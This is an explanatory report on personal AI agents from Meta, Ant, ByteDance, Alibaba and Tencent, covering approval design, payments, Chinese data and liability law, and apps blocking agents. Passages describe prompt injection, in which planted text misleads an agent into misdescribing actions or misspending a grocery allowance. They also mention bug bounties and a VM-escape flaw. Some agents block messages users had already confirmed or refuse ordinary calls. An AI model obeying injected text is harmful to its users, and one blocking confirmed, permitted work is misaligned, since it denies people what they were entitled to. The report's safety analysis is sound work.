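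When Sentinel needs approval, it asks the user directly instead of going through the model. Otherwise, a misled agent could describe a harmful action as harmless. Separate AI models also inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to spot prompt injection. These models reduce the risk, but they can make mistakes too.

But Sentinel can do little about a permitted action that is wrong. If Muse has permission to email the dinner guests and writes eight o'clock instead of seven, the message looks normal, because Sentinel checks whether Muse may send it and doesn't know when dinner is.

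Muse also keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, which can help the user find out what happened after a mistake. Reading the record might also have helped the Meta employee whose ticket monitor stopped without warning, if it includes scheduled checks that failed to run.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well these protections work. Meta pays up to $300,000 to people who report security flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Such large rewards suggest that Meta takes the problem seriously and expects people to find flaws. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that engineers found serious weaknesses in the isolation of users' machines shortly before the release and hurried to fix them.

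### Paying with a one-time card

Muse can pay through Link, a payment service from the American company Stripe. When the user approves a purchase, Link creates a card number that works only once. The shop charges that number and never receives the user's real one, so criminals who later steal the shop's customer records can't use the card number in them.

Link also provides some protection after the purchase. According to Meta, it covers lost or damaged items and price drops, charges no fee for returns and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. Muse was the first AI agent these protections covered. They should help if the agent orders shoes in the wrong size, but would probably help less if it books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong night, because there is nothing to send back.

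A one-time card protects the user's card details, and a spending limit caps how much money an agent can lose. Stripe has introduced agent payment permissions with such limits, according to 财经网. A user might let an agent spend up to 300 yuan on groceries each week, so that one bad order costs at most 300 yuan. But the limit doesn't ensure that the agent buys well, and it could still spend the full amount on food the household won't eat.

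Stripe said in September that purchases by agents through Link had grown 38-fold in a month. The total may still be small, since a rise from 100 purchases to 3,800 would be 38-fold.

LingGuang cannot complete an Alipay payment, so users can check the shop and the amount before they pay. This is less convenient than Muse, but it also protects users' money, because a wrong choice costs them nothing until they pay for it.

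### How often should an agent ask?

财经网 reports that Claude Duet, a personal agent from Anthropic, can read, draft and prepare on its own, but shows the user the exact content and waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment or signs a document. For example, it could fill in a whole insurance claim and stop before submitting it. Like Muse and LingGuang, it doesn't see the user's passwords.

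Requiring approval only for messages and payments is appealing because the agent's preparation is usually easy to undo. A user can delete a bad draft in a minute, but sending a bad email may end a friendship. However, people who use an agent for many small jobs will still have to approve a lot of messages and payments, and they may start doing so without reading them.

Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which used to ask for permission at every step. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The drop in attention is more worrying than the approval rate, which alone doesn't prove carelessness because most of the requests may have been sensible. Anthropic later added a mode that handles some approvals automatically.

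Meta's executives similarly told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may do so by reflex. Muse therefore requires approval for more sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks if the user has already authorised them.

This fits with Zhang Xin's objection to constant confirmation. But an unnamed researcher in the same 财经网 article says that as an agent gains access to more services, its maker has to be clearer about what it may do and how the user confirms important steps. Liu Yi, a vice president at Tencent Cloud, expects people to hand over more as they come to trust the protections, when an agent could start doing some low-risk things unprompted.

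These people largely agree that an agent should ask about important actions and skip trivial ones, but they don't settle which actions are important or how much an agent should decide without asking. An invented example shows why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a month, including 20 sensitive ones that spend money or send a message, and gets 5% of each kind wrong. That makes 10 mistakes, one of them serious. Suppose also that the user catches 30% of mistakes when asked about every action, and 80% when asked only about the sensitive ones.

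| The agent asks about | Requests per month | Mistakes that get through | Serious mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Sensitive actions only | 20 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Asking less often lets more mistakes through overall, but fewer serious ones. This result depends on how much attention people lose, which probably varies widely. It also depends on the agent sorting its actions correctly, since a calendar change that looks trivial could remove a hospital appointment.

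Users can spot a mistake in seconds if an approval request shows the recipient, the full text and the price, whereas "Allow LingGuang to continue?" gives them almost nothing to check. An agent can also ask once for approval of a whole plan, such as rebooking a flight on the same day for up to 1,100 yuan, and ask again only if it can't stay within those terms.

An agent can also be too cautious. If it often blocks messages that the user has already confirmed, as LingGuang did in 极客公园's test, people may switch to one with fewer protections.

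### Promises and technical guarantees

Muse's ordinary cloud computer is designed to keep other users out, but the protection from Meta itself is a promise. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that company policy bars staff from looking inside users' machines, although it would be technically possible. This protection depends on staff following the policy, while a technical guarantee would hold even if someone at the company wanted to break it.

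Meta's assurance that it keeps users' conversations away from its advertising systems is similar. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* calls this a policy rather than a property of the system, and points out that Meta could revoke it. The promise still has some value because regulators and customers can hold Meta to it, but Meta has a continuing incentive to revoke it because its main business is advertising.

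Users' data is less protected from use in training than from use in advertising. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they turn this off. Dobler (2026) reports in *Meta Muse startet in der EU, KI-Training ist aktiviert* that the setting is also on by default in the European Union. Many people never change default settings, so the default probably affects more users than the right to opt out does.

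Meta plans to turn some of its promises into a technical guarantee with Muse Confidential VM. It would encrypt the whole cloud computer, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. At the September launch, Meta said it would release the feature "later this year". Fried still called it "soon-to-be-available" on 25 September, and there was no known report of its release by 7 December, when Muse reached the EU.

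The design depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where programs can work on sensitive data. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The data should stay private even if someone takes over the operating system. This is the important difference from Muse's current machine, where the company running the computer could see the data.

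Meta also plans to let selected security firms audit the system and to publish the programs it runs. Users' devices could then check that they are connecting to the published version and not to one that secretly copies the data, so users would not have to trust Meta about which software it had installed.

Meta has built a similar system before. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system for summarising messages that is designed to keep even Meta from reading them. Before its launch, the security company Trail of Bits examined it and found several flaws that compromised this privacy, all of which Meta then fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the hardware is no "silver bullet", because any input the system fails to check can become a weakness. The audit is evidence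 both that such systems can have privacy flaws and that outside review can find them.

Even a perfect Confidential VM would leave some data outside it. Sheasha writes that Muse, as launched, sends limited data out of the user's machine for the language model to process. The confidential version would have to protect the data during that processing too. When Muse books a table, the restaurant learns the guest's name and phone number, and Google still stores the user's Gmail.

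Ant hasn't announced a comparable private mode in the release text or its description of APASS. LingGuang runs on Ant's servers and has to read the bills to analyse them, so Ant could almost certainly access them if its policies allowed it. LingGuang's privacy policy, not APASS, determines how long Ant keeps that data, whether Ant trains models on it and which companies receive it. Chinese law limits what such a policy can allow.

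### What Chinese law requires

The main law is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It covers Ant's use of the data whether a person or an agent reads it. Article 6 limits a company to the minimum data it needs for a clear purpose. An agent looking for forgotten subscriptions has a good reason to read a year of bills, because some subscriptions renew annually, but it has little reason to read ten years of them.

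Article 28 classifies financial accounts, health information, a person's movements and any personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive data, so a general "I agree" at installation isn't enough if the company relies on consent. LingGuang asks for permission before reading Alipay bills, which fits this rule. Article 31 requires a parent's or guardian's consent for data about a child under 14, which affects the school notices that LingGuang reads for parents.

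A school group chat contains other families' data. One parent can agree to let LingGuang read it, but can't consent for the teacher or the other thirty parents. The law exempts people who handle data for their own family affairs, and a parent reading the chat clearly qualifies. The exemption is much less certain to help Ant when its agent reads the same chat, because it covers natural persons, not companies.

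Users also have rights after they connect a service:

- Article 15 lets them withdraw consent and requires the company to make this convenient.
- Article 16 prevents a company from refusing its service to someone who withholds consent, unless it needs the data to provide that service. LingGuang may refuse to review bills it can't see, but it can't refuse to track air fares because the user won't share them.
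- Article 47 requires a company to delete personal information when the user withdraws consent, with some exceptions. This should cover copies in the agent's memory as well as the original bills.

Article 24 may matter more as agents start to recommend products. It forbids companies from using automated decisions to give people unreasonably different prices, and requires them to let people refuse personalised marketing. Ant knows what a LingGuang user has paid for cat food, which would help a shop decide how much to charge. There is no evidence that Ant shares this information for that purpose.

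China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, add rules for AI services offered to the public. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share users' inputs and records that could identify them. To train models on personal information, they need the person's consent or another legal basis. A Chinese company therefore can't automatically use everything its agent reads for training, although users may consent without reading the terms.

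Automated payments come under different rules, which the People's Bank of China issued in 2015. These limit payments from a balance held with a payment company according to how well the company verifies the customer. Its checks can include a password, a one-time code or a fingerprint. If it uses fewer than two valid checks, the customer can spend at most 1,000 yuan a day from the balance, and the company must promise to cover any losses in full. Payments that an agent makes without fresh verification from the user might well fall under this limit.

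Since July 2024, regulations under the consumer protection law have required businesses to alert customers clearly before a subscription renews automatically. LingGuang, which looks for forgotten subscriptions, still finds unwanted renewals, which suggests that people miss these notices or that some businesses don't send them properly.

### Who pays for a mistake?

These laws were mostly written before personal agents existed, so they cover payments, contracts and data but don't specifically assign responsibility for an agent's decisions. China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, comes closest. Under Article 48, a contract made through an automated information system binds the party that uses the system. If an agent orders a humidifier for its user, the shop can probably treat the order as the user's own.

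The loss then depends on what went wrong. The table applies the main rules to some likely cases. The last column is an interpretation, since a court could rule differently in an unusual case.

| What happens | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a payment the user never authorised | E-Commerce Law, Article 57 | The payment company, unless it proves the user was at fault |
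| The payment system sends the wrong amount | E-Commerce Law, Article 55 | The payment company, unless it proves it didn't cause the error |
| The agent chooses the wrong product and the user confirms it | E-Commerce Law, Article 48 | The user, unless they can return it |
| The company mishandles personal data | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 69 | The company, unless it proves it wasn't at fault |

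The third case is the most likely for LingGuang, because the user completes each purchase in Alipay. If LingGuang recommends a flight on the wrong day and the user pays 1,100 yuan without noticing, Alipay has carried out the payment the user approved and the airline has sold a valid ticket. The user would have to pay any cancellation fee or try to recover it from Ant.

The consumer protection law usually lets users return goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason, though the buyer normally pays the postage. Exceptions include fresh food, custom-made goods and downloaded software, so a user could usually return a humidifier ordered by mistake, but not a birthday cake.

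A claim against Ant would depend on LingGuang's terms and on whether Ant had been careless. Article 506 of the Civil Code invalidates contract clauses that excuse a company from liability for property losses it causes deliberately or through gross negligence. Ordinary mistakes are harder to claim for, because a language model can pick the wrong date even when its maker has taken reasonable care, and few people would go to court over a cancellation fee.

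Confirming a payment gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but it also makes it harder to argue in a later legal dispute that the payment was unauthorised. A user who approves without checking gets little of this protection and still takes on the responsibility.

Standing permissions are harder to judge. If a user lets an agent spend up to 300 yuan a week on groceries, and planted text makes it spend 250 yuan on something else, the purchase is within the spending limit but outside the permission's purpose. The user would say they never authorised it, and the payment company could reply that it received a valid instruction from an agent the user had chosen. The user would have a much stronger case if the permission named the shop and the type of goods than if it only set an amount.

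A reliable record would help settle such a dispute. 财经网 reports that Google and other companies are developing payment protocols that let the shop, the payment company and the agent verify what the user wanted, what they authorised and what happened. With such a record, the user could show that they asked for groceries, and the payment company could show which instruction it received.

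## Why do Chinese agents struggle to act inside other companies' apps?

Chinese agents struggle mostly because the companies that own the apps block them. An agent can operate the phone's screen, use a website or go through an official connector, and the owner of the service can block all three. American companies block agents too, but a few Chinese companies own most of the apps that people in China use every day, so an agent loses access to much more when one of them refuses.

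### Three ways to reach a service

An agent that operates the screen uses an app much as a person does. To find the cheapest headphones, it opens Taobao, finds the search box in an image of the screen, simulates a tap on it and types in the product name. It reads the results, then opens JD and starts again. 重庆商报's *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025) describes videos in which ByteDance's phone assistant compared prices this way and ordered the cheapest product. This method is attractive because it can work with any app, even if the app's owner has built nothing for agents.

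The agent needs permission to see the screen and simulate taps. A phone maker can grant this, or the agent can use accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities control a phone. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs through accessibility permissions. Some phones switched the permission off after a task, while others left it on after the agent hailed a taxi.

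Using a website in a browser is similar, except that the browser can run on a cloud computer, so the agent doesn't have to operate the user's phone. This works well for public information such as prices. Anything personal requires a login, and LingGuang failed at that step when 极客公园's reviewer asked it to read a Taobao shopping cart.

With an official connector, the agent sends a request in a fixed format and gets the answer back as data, so a page redesign doesn't disrupt it. The connector also identifies the request to the service as coming from an agent. But the agent can use only the functions the service's owner offers, and some owners offer none. In March 2026, Sacks wrote that the map app Gaode and the workplace app Feishu supported MCP, while Meituan, which handles food delivery, restaurant bookings and tickets, did not.

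| Route | What it needs | Where it breaks | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screen | Permission to read the screen and simulate taps | New layouts, pop-ups and tests for bots | The app's owner or the phone maker |
| Website in a browser | A website with the same functions as the app, and often a login | Login codes, pages that don't load and functions that exist only in the app | The website's owner |
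| Official connector | A connection the service's owner has built, and the user's authorisation | Missing functions and request limits | The service's owner |

### Why Muse's route works less well in China

Muse relies heavily on email and websites. An American who books a flight usually receives the confirmation by email. Muse can find the flight number there, check for delays on the airline's website and fill in the form to change the booking, if the airline allows it. According to 智东西, people outside China often get their orders, itineraries and spending records by email, so an agent with access to a mailbox and a browser can gather much of the information it needs.

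In China, information that an agent could find in email elsewhere is spread across separate apps. A traveller might buy a ticket in a travel app, pay with Alipay and get notice of a delay in the travel app. An agent that reads the traveller's email may see none of this. LingGuang did find a trial user's credit-card fee through email, but email covers a smaller part of people's lives in China.

The browser also helps less because many Chinese businesses serve customers through mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat or Alipay and that an ordinary browser can't open. Sacks compares WeChat and Alipay to operating systems, because developers build for them as they would for Windows or Android. Both are also designed to keep users inside and tend not to share data with outside services.

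Sacks points to a second difficulty for agents built into phones. Android phones elsewhere share a set of Google services, but China blocks Google, so each Chinese manufacturer has its own app store, cloud services and notifications. Developers have to adapt their software for each manufacturer. LingGuang mostly avoids this problem by working in the cloud.

Chinese agents also have fewer alternatives when a company blocks them. Amazon barred Muse from automated access on the day Muse launched, according to a column that DoNews republished, but the agent could still use other shops and do much else because American services are spread over so many websites. Chinese services are concentrated in the hands of a few giants, according to the same column. A Chinese agent that Tencent and Alibaba both refuse loses the main messaging app, both main payment services and the largest shopping site.

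### The first Doubao phone

ByteDance tried to get around these barriers with an agent that operates the phone's screen. On 1 December 2025, the Chinese phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 with a preview of ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant. The phone cost 3,499 yuan ($495) and was available only to developers and people in the industry. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that a user could tell the assistant to make bookings, order goods, track parcels across several platforms or reply to messages, and it would switch between the apps by itself.

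ZTE gave the assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that lets a program simulate a user's taps. Phone makers usually keep it for their own system software. 极客公园 adds that the assistant could read the screen and operate apps in the background, while ordinary accessibility tools need the app to be open on screen.

Within days, WeChat began reporting an abnormal login environment and logging people out when they used the assistant in the app. The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps showed warnings to turn off the assistant before continuing. Users also reported login problems, repeated bot checks and crashes in Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the ticketing app Damai.

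WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that the assistant may have triggered its existing security controls. This is plausible, because apps like WeChat check for software that imitates a user, as the assistant did.

ByteDance replied on the social network Weibo on 3 December. It denied any hacking, acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission, and said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent. It also said that the assistant didn't make payments or complete identity checks for the user, and that ByteDance didn't store screen contents in the cloud or train models on them.

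Sacks describes a video, since removed, that made some users doubt this. It showed a person's bank balance in the Doubao app on other devices they had logged in to. The claim and the video could both be true if the assistant had mentioned the balance in a chat and Doubao had copied the chat to those devices. But the balance had still left the phone, which would worry a bank.

On 5 December the Doubao team announced that it had cut back what its assistant could do, according to Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025). The assistant could no longer operate financial apps or competitive games, or collect the points and rewards that apps offer for activity. These limits calmed the dispute but didn't set a general rule on which apps an agent could use.

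### The refusals of October 2026

ByteDance proposed the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) on 14 September 2026, when it released the consumer version of its assistant. The protocol lets an app's developer declare what the assistant may do in the app. 罗 (2026) explains in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* that a developer can forbid all actions or only certain ones, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. A shopping app could therefore let the assistant search for headphones but keep it away from the payment page.

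Under SAEP, according to ByteDance's description in 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), the phone's software checks the agent's identity, the phone's security rules, the app's declaration and the user's permission before the assistant acts. If any of these rules out the action, the system should block it, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. The software also records each requested action, the page it was requested on and the result.

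For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's apps, and a few others whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually let it operate every app whose developer hadn't refused, in an order based on risk.

The new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September, starting at 5,999 yuan. 钛媒体's *谁在押注 Personal AI，谁又在害怕 Personal AI？* reports that nearly 400,000 people had reserved one. By the end of the month, some buyers couldn't stay logged in to Tencent's game Honor of Kings, and ByteDance said it was discussing the problem with Tencent.

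On 14 October, ByteDance published a list of third-party apps that had refused to connect to its Doubao phone assistant. 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, counted 151 that morning, and ByteDance had raised the number to 155 by the evening.

| Owner or group | Apps that refused | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and related companies | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Yuanbao, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and related companies | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Gaode, Qwen |
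| Kuaishou and related companies | 14 | The video app Kuaishou |
| Meituan and related companies | 11 | Meituan |
| Ezviz and related companies | 7 | Smart-home apps |
| Others | 34 | Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, DeepSeek, Kimi, Mijia, several banks |

Tencent and Alibaba account for 57% of the 151 apps listed as refusing to connect to Doubao's phone assistant. The list covers a tiny share of China's apps, but these are the ones that matter most. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* notes that most of them rank near the top of the download charts and that together they cover messaging, shopping, takeaways, maps and banking.

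People can still install all these apps on the phone and use them by hand. The assistant can set alarms, search files, summarise recordings and answer questions about what is on the screen. But users have to do the tapping themselves to compare a product on Taobao and Pinduoduo and buy the cheaper one. Having the assistant do such tasks was the main reason to buy the phone.

### Why the owners refused

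ByteDance's list names the apps but gives no reasons, and the apps' owners have said little publicly. WeChat's December statement was about security. Tencent's games division bans unauthorised third-party software in its games, which makes sense because a program that taps the screen perfectly could also cheat.

吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests likely reasons why the other types of app refused the assistant access. Messaging apps hold private messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. Shops have to deal with mistaken orders and refunds, and it is often unclear who should pay for an agent's errors. Banks need to know who is moving the money. Sacks reports that the banks couldn't tell the assistant's actions from the user's, so a criminal controlling the assistant would have looked like a customer.

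But the owners also have commercial reasons to refuse. A shopping app earns money from advertising and from the order in which it shows products. If an agent reads the results and buys the cheapest pair of headphones, nobody sees the adverts. 钛媒体 points out that Alibaba's own agent is allowed to use Taobao while other companies' agents are not, and asks how Taobao would price its search advertising once AI does most of the searching. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had taken some of other companies' business and might want all of it.

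Security alone is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek and Kimi, because they are chatbots and don't handle the user's bank account. 吕 thinks competition is part of the reason, because with access, ByteDance's assistant could use a rival's chatbot as a tool and keep the customer for itself.

SAEP somewhat weakens the security argument, since an app owner worried only about payments could have blocked just the payment pages. But ByteDance designed SAEP, and ByteDance's assistant runs on the phone that enforces SAEP's limits. An owner would have to trust a competitor to apply those limits properly, and after the events of December a bank might well prefer to refuse access altogether.

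Some of the same companies accept agents through official connections. StepFun, a Chinese AI start-up, released a phone in October with an agent called Amoo, which uses interfaces that its partners provide. According to 钛媒体, the first partners include Alipay and Meituan, which both refused the Doubao assistant. WeChat published guidance in June on connecting mini-programs to AI, and JD, Meituan, the travel company Ctrip and the taxi app Didi signed up. These companies want to decide what an agent can do and keep a record of it. That helps with both security and business, so their choice of official connections doesn't show which matters more to them.

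ByteDance isn't the only company to have had this problem. A few weeks before the first Doubao phone came out, WeChat users reported that Tencent seemed to have stopped Huawei's phone assistant from starting calls in the app.

An industry standard also gives the owners' position some support. On the day the first Doubao phone launched, a Chinese committee on cloud computing standards issued guidelines that bar agents from getting past an app's security checks by imitating the user. The committee envisages double authorisation, where both the user and the app must agree, but admits that a reliable system for this will take time. ByteDance moved closer to this position over the year. In December it stressed that the user had consented, but under SAEP it promised to respect an app's refusal even if the user wants the assistant to go ahead.

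The system isn't quite double authorisation, though, because ByteDance treats an app's silence as agreement.

### Why LingGuang can't simply pay

LingGuang should have an easier time than ByteDance's assistant, because Ant runs Alipay and is partly owned by Alibaba, which owns Taobao. The column that DoNews republished predicted before the release that LingGuang wouldn't need to operate the screen, because it could call Alipay and DingTalk directly.

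This was true for reading bills and school notices, but not for spending money. In a test published on 5 November, AI故事计划 found that LingGuang 2.0 couldn't complete an Alipay payment or buy something on Taobao. It concluded that the close ties between Ant and Alibaba hadn't removed the boundaries between their data, permissions and services. No later test of either task is known, so Ant may have changed this since.

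The two limits probably have different causes. Taobao belongs to Alibaba, which has its own agent, Qwen, and little reason to send customers to LingGuang. Alipay, however, belongs to Ant, so Ant could presumably let LingGuang pay if it wanted to.

Ant already has much of the technology in AI Pay, which lets Luckin's customers order and pay for a coffee in one chat. According to 财经网, before Alipay introduced AI Pay in September 2025, customers could order by chatting with Luckin's assistant, Lucky AI, but had to pay on a separate page. A year later, when 极客公园's reviewer asked LingGuang for a Luckin coffee, it could only offer a link to a coupon.

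Lucky AI's task is much simpler than LingGuang's. Luckin runs the assistant and knows its own menu and prices, so it can turn "an iced latte" into an exact order, and the customer is there to check the order and prove who they are. LingGuang would have to do this for thousands of merchants, often with nobody there to check the order, because its main selling point is that it keeps working after the user has gone.

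Ant could add AI Pay to LingGuang for purchases that the user confirms in the chat, so the user wouldn't have to switch to Alipay. Letting LingGuang buy a plane ticket on its own when the fare drops overnight is a much bigger step. APASS can store the permission for it, but somebody still has to bear the loss if LingGuang buys a ticket for the wrong day.

### Western services object too

The American restaurant-booking service Resy has some of the same objections. It has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and in August 2026 it banned at least one such user. Jackson (2026) writes in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* that this user's agent had looked for a table at a popular New York steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day".

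Resy objected to bots long before Muse existed. Its *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* explains that people who book through bots or resellers often cancel late or don't turn up, which costs restaurants money. Resy has said it blocks bot traffic, cancels suspicious reservations and closes accounts. A personal agent that books one table for its owner causes little of this harm, but Resy can't easily tell it apart from a reseller's bot, particularly if the agent checks for tables every few seconds.

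Like Meituan, Resy refuses agents that imitate a user but accepts one that uses an official connection. American Recruiters' *AmEx links Resy with Claude for restaurant bookings* reports that American Express, which owns Resy, has connected Resy to Anthropic's Claude, so diners can see available tables and book one in a chat.

Other American companies set their own terms for agents. The review site Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for its data, according to a report in The Verge summarised in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026). Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on users' behalf. Perplexity called Amazon a "bully" and argued that people have the right to choose their own AI tools, which is close to ByteDance's early argument about user consent.

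Amazon relied on its conditions of use to block Muse. A website can normally list unwanted automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse gave no name Amazon could list. SAEP at least gives Chinese developers a clear way to refuse a particular agent.

Access in the United States may also be getting harder. In late November, American Express told customers that AI agents using their passwords to sign in "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Agents can still get some of the same information from bank and shop emails, but LingGuang's users have this option much less often.

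## Which other Chinese companies are building personal agents?

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and several start-ups are building personal agents or something close to them. In early December 2026, the agents from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were still open only to invited users or small test groups.

| Maker | Product | What users could get | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen Go! (千问Go！) | Part of the Qwen app, by application | 24 November |
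| ByteDance | Xiaodou (小豆) | Separate app, by invitation | 3 December |
| Tencent | Xiaowei (小微) | Small test inside WeChat | 24 November |
| Tencent | Xiaoyuan (小元) | Chance to apply for a first test | 28 November |
| Tencent | LightVela | Trial for developers | 5 November |
| Baidu | Kuku AI (库库AI) | Open to everyone, mostly for office work | 5 November |
| Manus | Cue | Separate app | 10 October |

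### Alibaba

Alibaba said at its cloud conference on 22 September that it would speed up work on a personal agent, and it introduced Qwen Go! on 13 October. 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026) reports that the agent is built into the existing Qwen app. Alibaba held no launch event, and people had to apply for access.

In the best-known example of Qwen Go!'s work, a tester remembered that a flight between Lanzhou and Hangzhou had been late, but not which one. As 申 describes in *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」* (2026), Qwen Go! opened a booking platform in the cloud and went through four orders with four airlines until it found the delayed flight. It phoned the airline, couldn't get past the automated voice system, and messaged customer service instead. Customer service first offered vouchers worth 70 yuan, then after several more messages agreed to pay 70 yuan in cash into the tester's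 Alipay account.

None of the LingGuang reviews describes a negotiation like this, but the agent may have used less judgement than it seems. 每日经济新闻's *“千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026) mentions only the agent pressing for cash, while 申 writes that the tester rejected the vouchers and the agent then argued for cash. 申's account is more detailed and probably closer to what happened. If so, the tester made the important decision and left the tedious arguing to the agent.

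Another tester knew that shops sometimes refund the difference when a price falls after a purchase, but didn't know how to claim the refund. Qwen Go! checked the tester's Taobao orders, found a frying pan that had become cheaper, and got 52 yuan back.

Both examples are successes that testers chose to share, and both tasks had a clear end. 每日经济新闻 points out that such cases don't yet show whether Qwen Go! can learn a user's habits over a long period.

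On 28 October, 程 asked Qwen Go! for a reminder to take vitamin D at eight every morning. It asked about the dose and how long to continue, then set the first reminder for the next day because eight o'clock had already passed. This worked well, but a phone alarm could do most of it. The reporter also asked for an app in which friends could vote on weekend plans. Qwen Go! warned that it could deliver only a single web page, since voting between several people needs a server.

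Alibaba had just announced a feature that should solve this problem. IT之家's *阿里AI智能体“千问Go！”上线“我的应用”功能* (2026) explains that "My apps" sets up the database and publishes the finished app. With permission, the app can use data from other Alibaba services, for example to turn old orders from the ticketing app Damai into an album of concert tickets. Users had to queue for the feature, so the reporter may not have had access.

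They also had to queue for Cloud Pro, which lets Qwen Go! operate a cloud phone as well as a cloud computer. The cloud phone may matter more for the rivalry with LingGuang, because it could open the apps and mini-programs that a cloud browser can't.

### ByteDance

ByteDance began testing a personal agent internally in April under the code name Spell. According to reports in late September, a release was expected within days, but outside users didn't get access until 24 November, when ByteDance launched an invitation-only test of a separate app called Xiaodou. According to 钛媒体, the Doubao team calls Xiaodou an exploratory product and plans to bring its abilities to the main Doubao app gradually.

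Xiaodou can watch prices, warn users before a restaurant voucher expires and point out calendar clashes, according to 头部财经's *字节节奏加快！C 端小豆、B 端AI同事先后亮相，Agent双线发力* (2026). The article, dated 3 December, describes the test as still invitation-only. On the same day, ByteDance opened a related workplace product, AI同事 ("AI colleague"), to all its business customers.

ByteDance has unusually varied data for a personal agent. Doubao holds people's conversations, Feishu holds their work documents, and Douyin records what they watch and buy. For *实测字节小豆* (2026), a 凤凰网 reporter tried ByteDance's agent, Xiaodou, for 24 hours and asked it to sort recently watched or saved Douyin videos into a Feishu table. It produced a table of 24 videos in a little over ten minutes, along with a summary of the reporter's research notes.

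Xiaodou also tried to help without being asked. Soon after the reporter connected Feishu, Xiaodou sent a message saying that a research project still lacked five important images. The reporter had never mentioned the project to Xiaodou and was impressed, but the project was already finished, and Xiaodou had read an old document that nobody had updated.

This is a difficult problem for any personal agent with access to someone's files, including LingGuang. People abandon plans without recording it, so a document can accurately list missing images for a project that no longer matters. When the reporter raised this, Xiaodou suggested marking finished projects and regularly clearing out old memories. That would work, but the user would have to do the maintenance.

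Xiaodou can phone businesses too, but neither of the reporter's two attempts succeeded. It refused to ask a swimming pool about lessons because they weren't among the services it could call about. It reached a restaurant and announced that the call was AI-generated and recorded, but the staff hung up when it had just begun to check the restaurant's name.

A better voice wouldn't necessarily fix this, because if a user has an agent call ten restaurants and books one, the other nine have answered a call that brought them no booking. 凤凰网, citing a September Reuters report, adds that Meta had tested having people handle some of Muse's phone tasks.

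Even ByteDance's own services aren't all connected to Xiaodou. It told the reporter that it couldn't read their personal data in the news app Toutiao or the video editor 剪映. It could analyse 16 of the reporter's Douyin videos, but the connection didn't provide view counts, so it used likes, saves, comments and shares instead.

### Tencent

Tencent has several personal-agent projects in different parts of the company. Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, has the most obvious advantage because other companies' agents can't easily reach WeChat's functions and mini-programs, and WeChat already holds many of the conversations in which people make plans. Xiaowei is meant to use those functions and mini-programs to let users send money, post updates or order a takeaway with one sentence.

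Tencent started developing Xiaowei, its AI agent for WeChat, in 2025 and began testing it in June 2026. That month, 钛媒体 cited a blogger who said the test had about a million users, most of them mini-program developers. In August, Tencent itself called the test small and said Xiaowei ran on WeLM, a model it had adapted for privacy, efficiency and use in WeChat (观点网, *腾讯启动微信AI智能体小微灰度测试 由定制模型WeLM驱动*, 2026).

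Xiaowei isn't really a personal agent yet. A product-management intern on the team told AI故事计划 that it couldn't watch ticket prices or make bookings, partly because it couldn't communicate with outside servers. It also couldn't plan a dinner with friends in Guangzhou, choose the restaurant and buy the set meal, though the intern expected it to do this eventually.

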